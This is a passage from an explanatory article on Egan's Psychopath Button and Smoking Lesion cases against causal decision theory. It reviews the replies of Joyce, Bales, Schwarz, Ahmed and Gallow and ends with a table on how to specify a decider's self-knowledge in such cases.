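Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, gives what he calls a "Simple Response" to another of Egan's cases, in which a lesion affects people who attempt murder, and he holds that this response also applies to similar cases. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* likewise concludes that CDT needs no modification.

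Bales (2020) argues that Egan's objection fails if options are intentions and the philosopher Michael Bratman's popular account of intentions is right. On that account, an intention is a commitment that settles what someone will do. It is doubtful that Paul could have such a commitment to pressing if he expected to abandon it as soon as he formed it.

### Why critics are not satisfied

Egan's intuition was that pressing is irrational, but Joyce's account still permits it. If 1,100 people in Paul's position all deliberate until they reach the tie and then pick, about 100 press, and about 90 of those are psychopaths who die. The pressers average −89 and the refrainers get 0, so it is hard to accept that both choices were equally good.

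*Egan and Agents* reports that informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly supported Egan's judgement. It also applies one of Lewis's criticisms of EDT to CDT. Lewis had compared followers of EDT to ostriches, because they avoid an act merely to avoid the bad news it would bring. But pressing the button would give Paul news about what the button was about to do to him, and a follower of CDT who leaves that news out of his calculation seems just as ostrich-like. The paper proposes using EDT except where the decider can tell in advance that EDT's way of using evidence would mislead him, as in the Smoking Lesion.

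Joyce's demand weakens this criticism but does not remove it. Paul takes account of the evidence from his leaning, but at the tie, on that evidence, the chance that he is a psychopath is only 1/11. He also knows that the chance would be 90% if he pressed. A follower of EDT uses the 90% figure before he acts. A follower of CDT can use it only after he has become confident that he will press, and someone who picks at the tie never becomes that confident.

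Gallow raises a related difficulty. A decider must drink from one of two vials, and a predictor that is right 60% of the time has poisoned the one it expects him to choose. On Joyce's view, he deliberates until the vials have equal expected utility and then picks one. But if he were deciding today whether to let himself pick tomorrow, then under CDT he would treat picking as 60% likely to kill him. Gallow can't see why the same process should be acceptable when it begins immediately.

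The same can happen to Paul. If he foresees that he will reach the tie and pick, leaving the button within reach is worth 1/11 × (−89), or about −8.1. According to CDT, he should have it locked away, even if doing so loses him up to 8.1, but once he is at the tie, he may press it. These verdicts are consistent for the same reason as CDT's advice about contracts in Newcomb's problem, but that doesn't make the permission to press any more attractive.

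Ahmed objects that someone who is indifferent between two acts can't be 90% confident of doing one of them without giving up control over what he does. Schwarz replies with the old philosophical example of Buridan's ass, a donkey that has to choose between two equally good stacks of hay. The donkey could settle on one stack and be confident of eating it, while still thinking the other just as good.

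Ahmed's more elaborate argument adds a second button. Button A is the one in Egan's case, which kills all psychopaths. Button B does the same for a small fee, but pressing it is no evidence that one is a psychopath. Everyone agrees that pressing B is better than doing nothing. In a choice between A and B, CDT recommends A, because it has the same effect without the fee. Ahmed concludes that CDT must also rank A above doing nothing.

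According to Schwarz, this assumes that A has the same value in every choice. If the only options are A and B, a follower of CDT becomes confident that he will press A, and therefore that he is a psychopath. On Schwarz's figures, A is then worth −90 and B −91. If the options are A and doing nothing, he settles at a 10% chance of pressing, and A is worth 0. The two rankings can't be combined because he has different beliefs in the two choices.

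Schwarz's answer is a good defence of CDT's consistency. Its drawback is that a causal decision theorist can't say how good an act is for someone without knowing the person's other options and what the person expects to do.

In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever case Newcomb-type problems already make against CDT. Someone who accepts two-boxing already accepts that an act can be rational even though it is a sign of a bad outcome. Many people still find Paul's choice clearer than the choice of boxes, perhaps because his act kills him if he is a psychopath, whereas taking the second box never makes a two-boxer poorer.

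A critic can also change the case so that Joyce's condition no longer helps. Suppose Paul can't observe his own leaning and learns what he will do only when his finger moves. He then gets no new evidence while he deliberates, so his probability stays at 0.05 and CDT recommends pressing. Schwarz allows that we can perhaps imagine such a person, but says that real people aren't like this and ideally rational people probably aren't either. This makes the revised case less realistic but not inconsistent, so a critic could still use it against a theory meant to cover every decision problem.

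### Writing the decider's self-knowledge into a case

A writer can prevent much of this confusion by specifying how the hidden trait affects the choice, what the decider can observe about himself, and when he has to act. Here is how to do so for a Smoking Lesion that tests EDT and a Psychopath Button that tests CDT:

| What to specify | Smoking Lesion | Psychopath Button |
|---|---|---|
| How the trait affects the choice | The lesion makes cravings more common and stronger | Psychopaths are more likely to act on a common desire |
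| What the decider knows of his desires | He feels a craving but can't tell how strong it is | He wants psychopaths dead, as nearly everyone does |
| What he can learn by deliberating | Nothing more about the strength of his craving | Which way he is leaning |
| His probability of having the trait | 0.78 if he smokes, 0.47 if he abstains | 0.05 at first, 0.9 if he presses, 0.01 if he refrains |
| When he must choose | After as much thought as he likes | After his probabilities have stopped changing |

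These probabilities have to be the decider's own, given everything he knows about himself at that stage.

The time limit can matter as much as the utilities. If the button will stop working in one second, Paul may have no chance to notice which way he is leaning, so the evidence Joyce requires him to use is no longer freely available. If he has all afternoon, the writer should work out what his probabilities will be at the end of it and use those to calculate CDT's recommendation. The writer also has to say how Paul chooses if he ends up with the two acts tied, because his own pick may be evidence about whether he is a psychopath, but a coin toss that picks for him is not.
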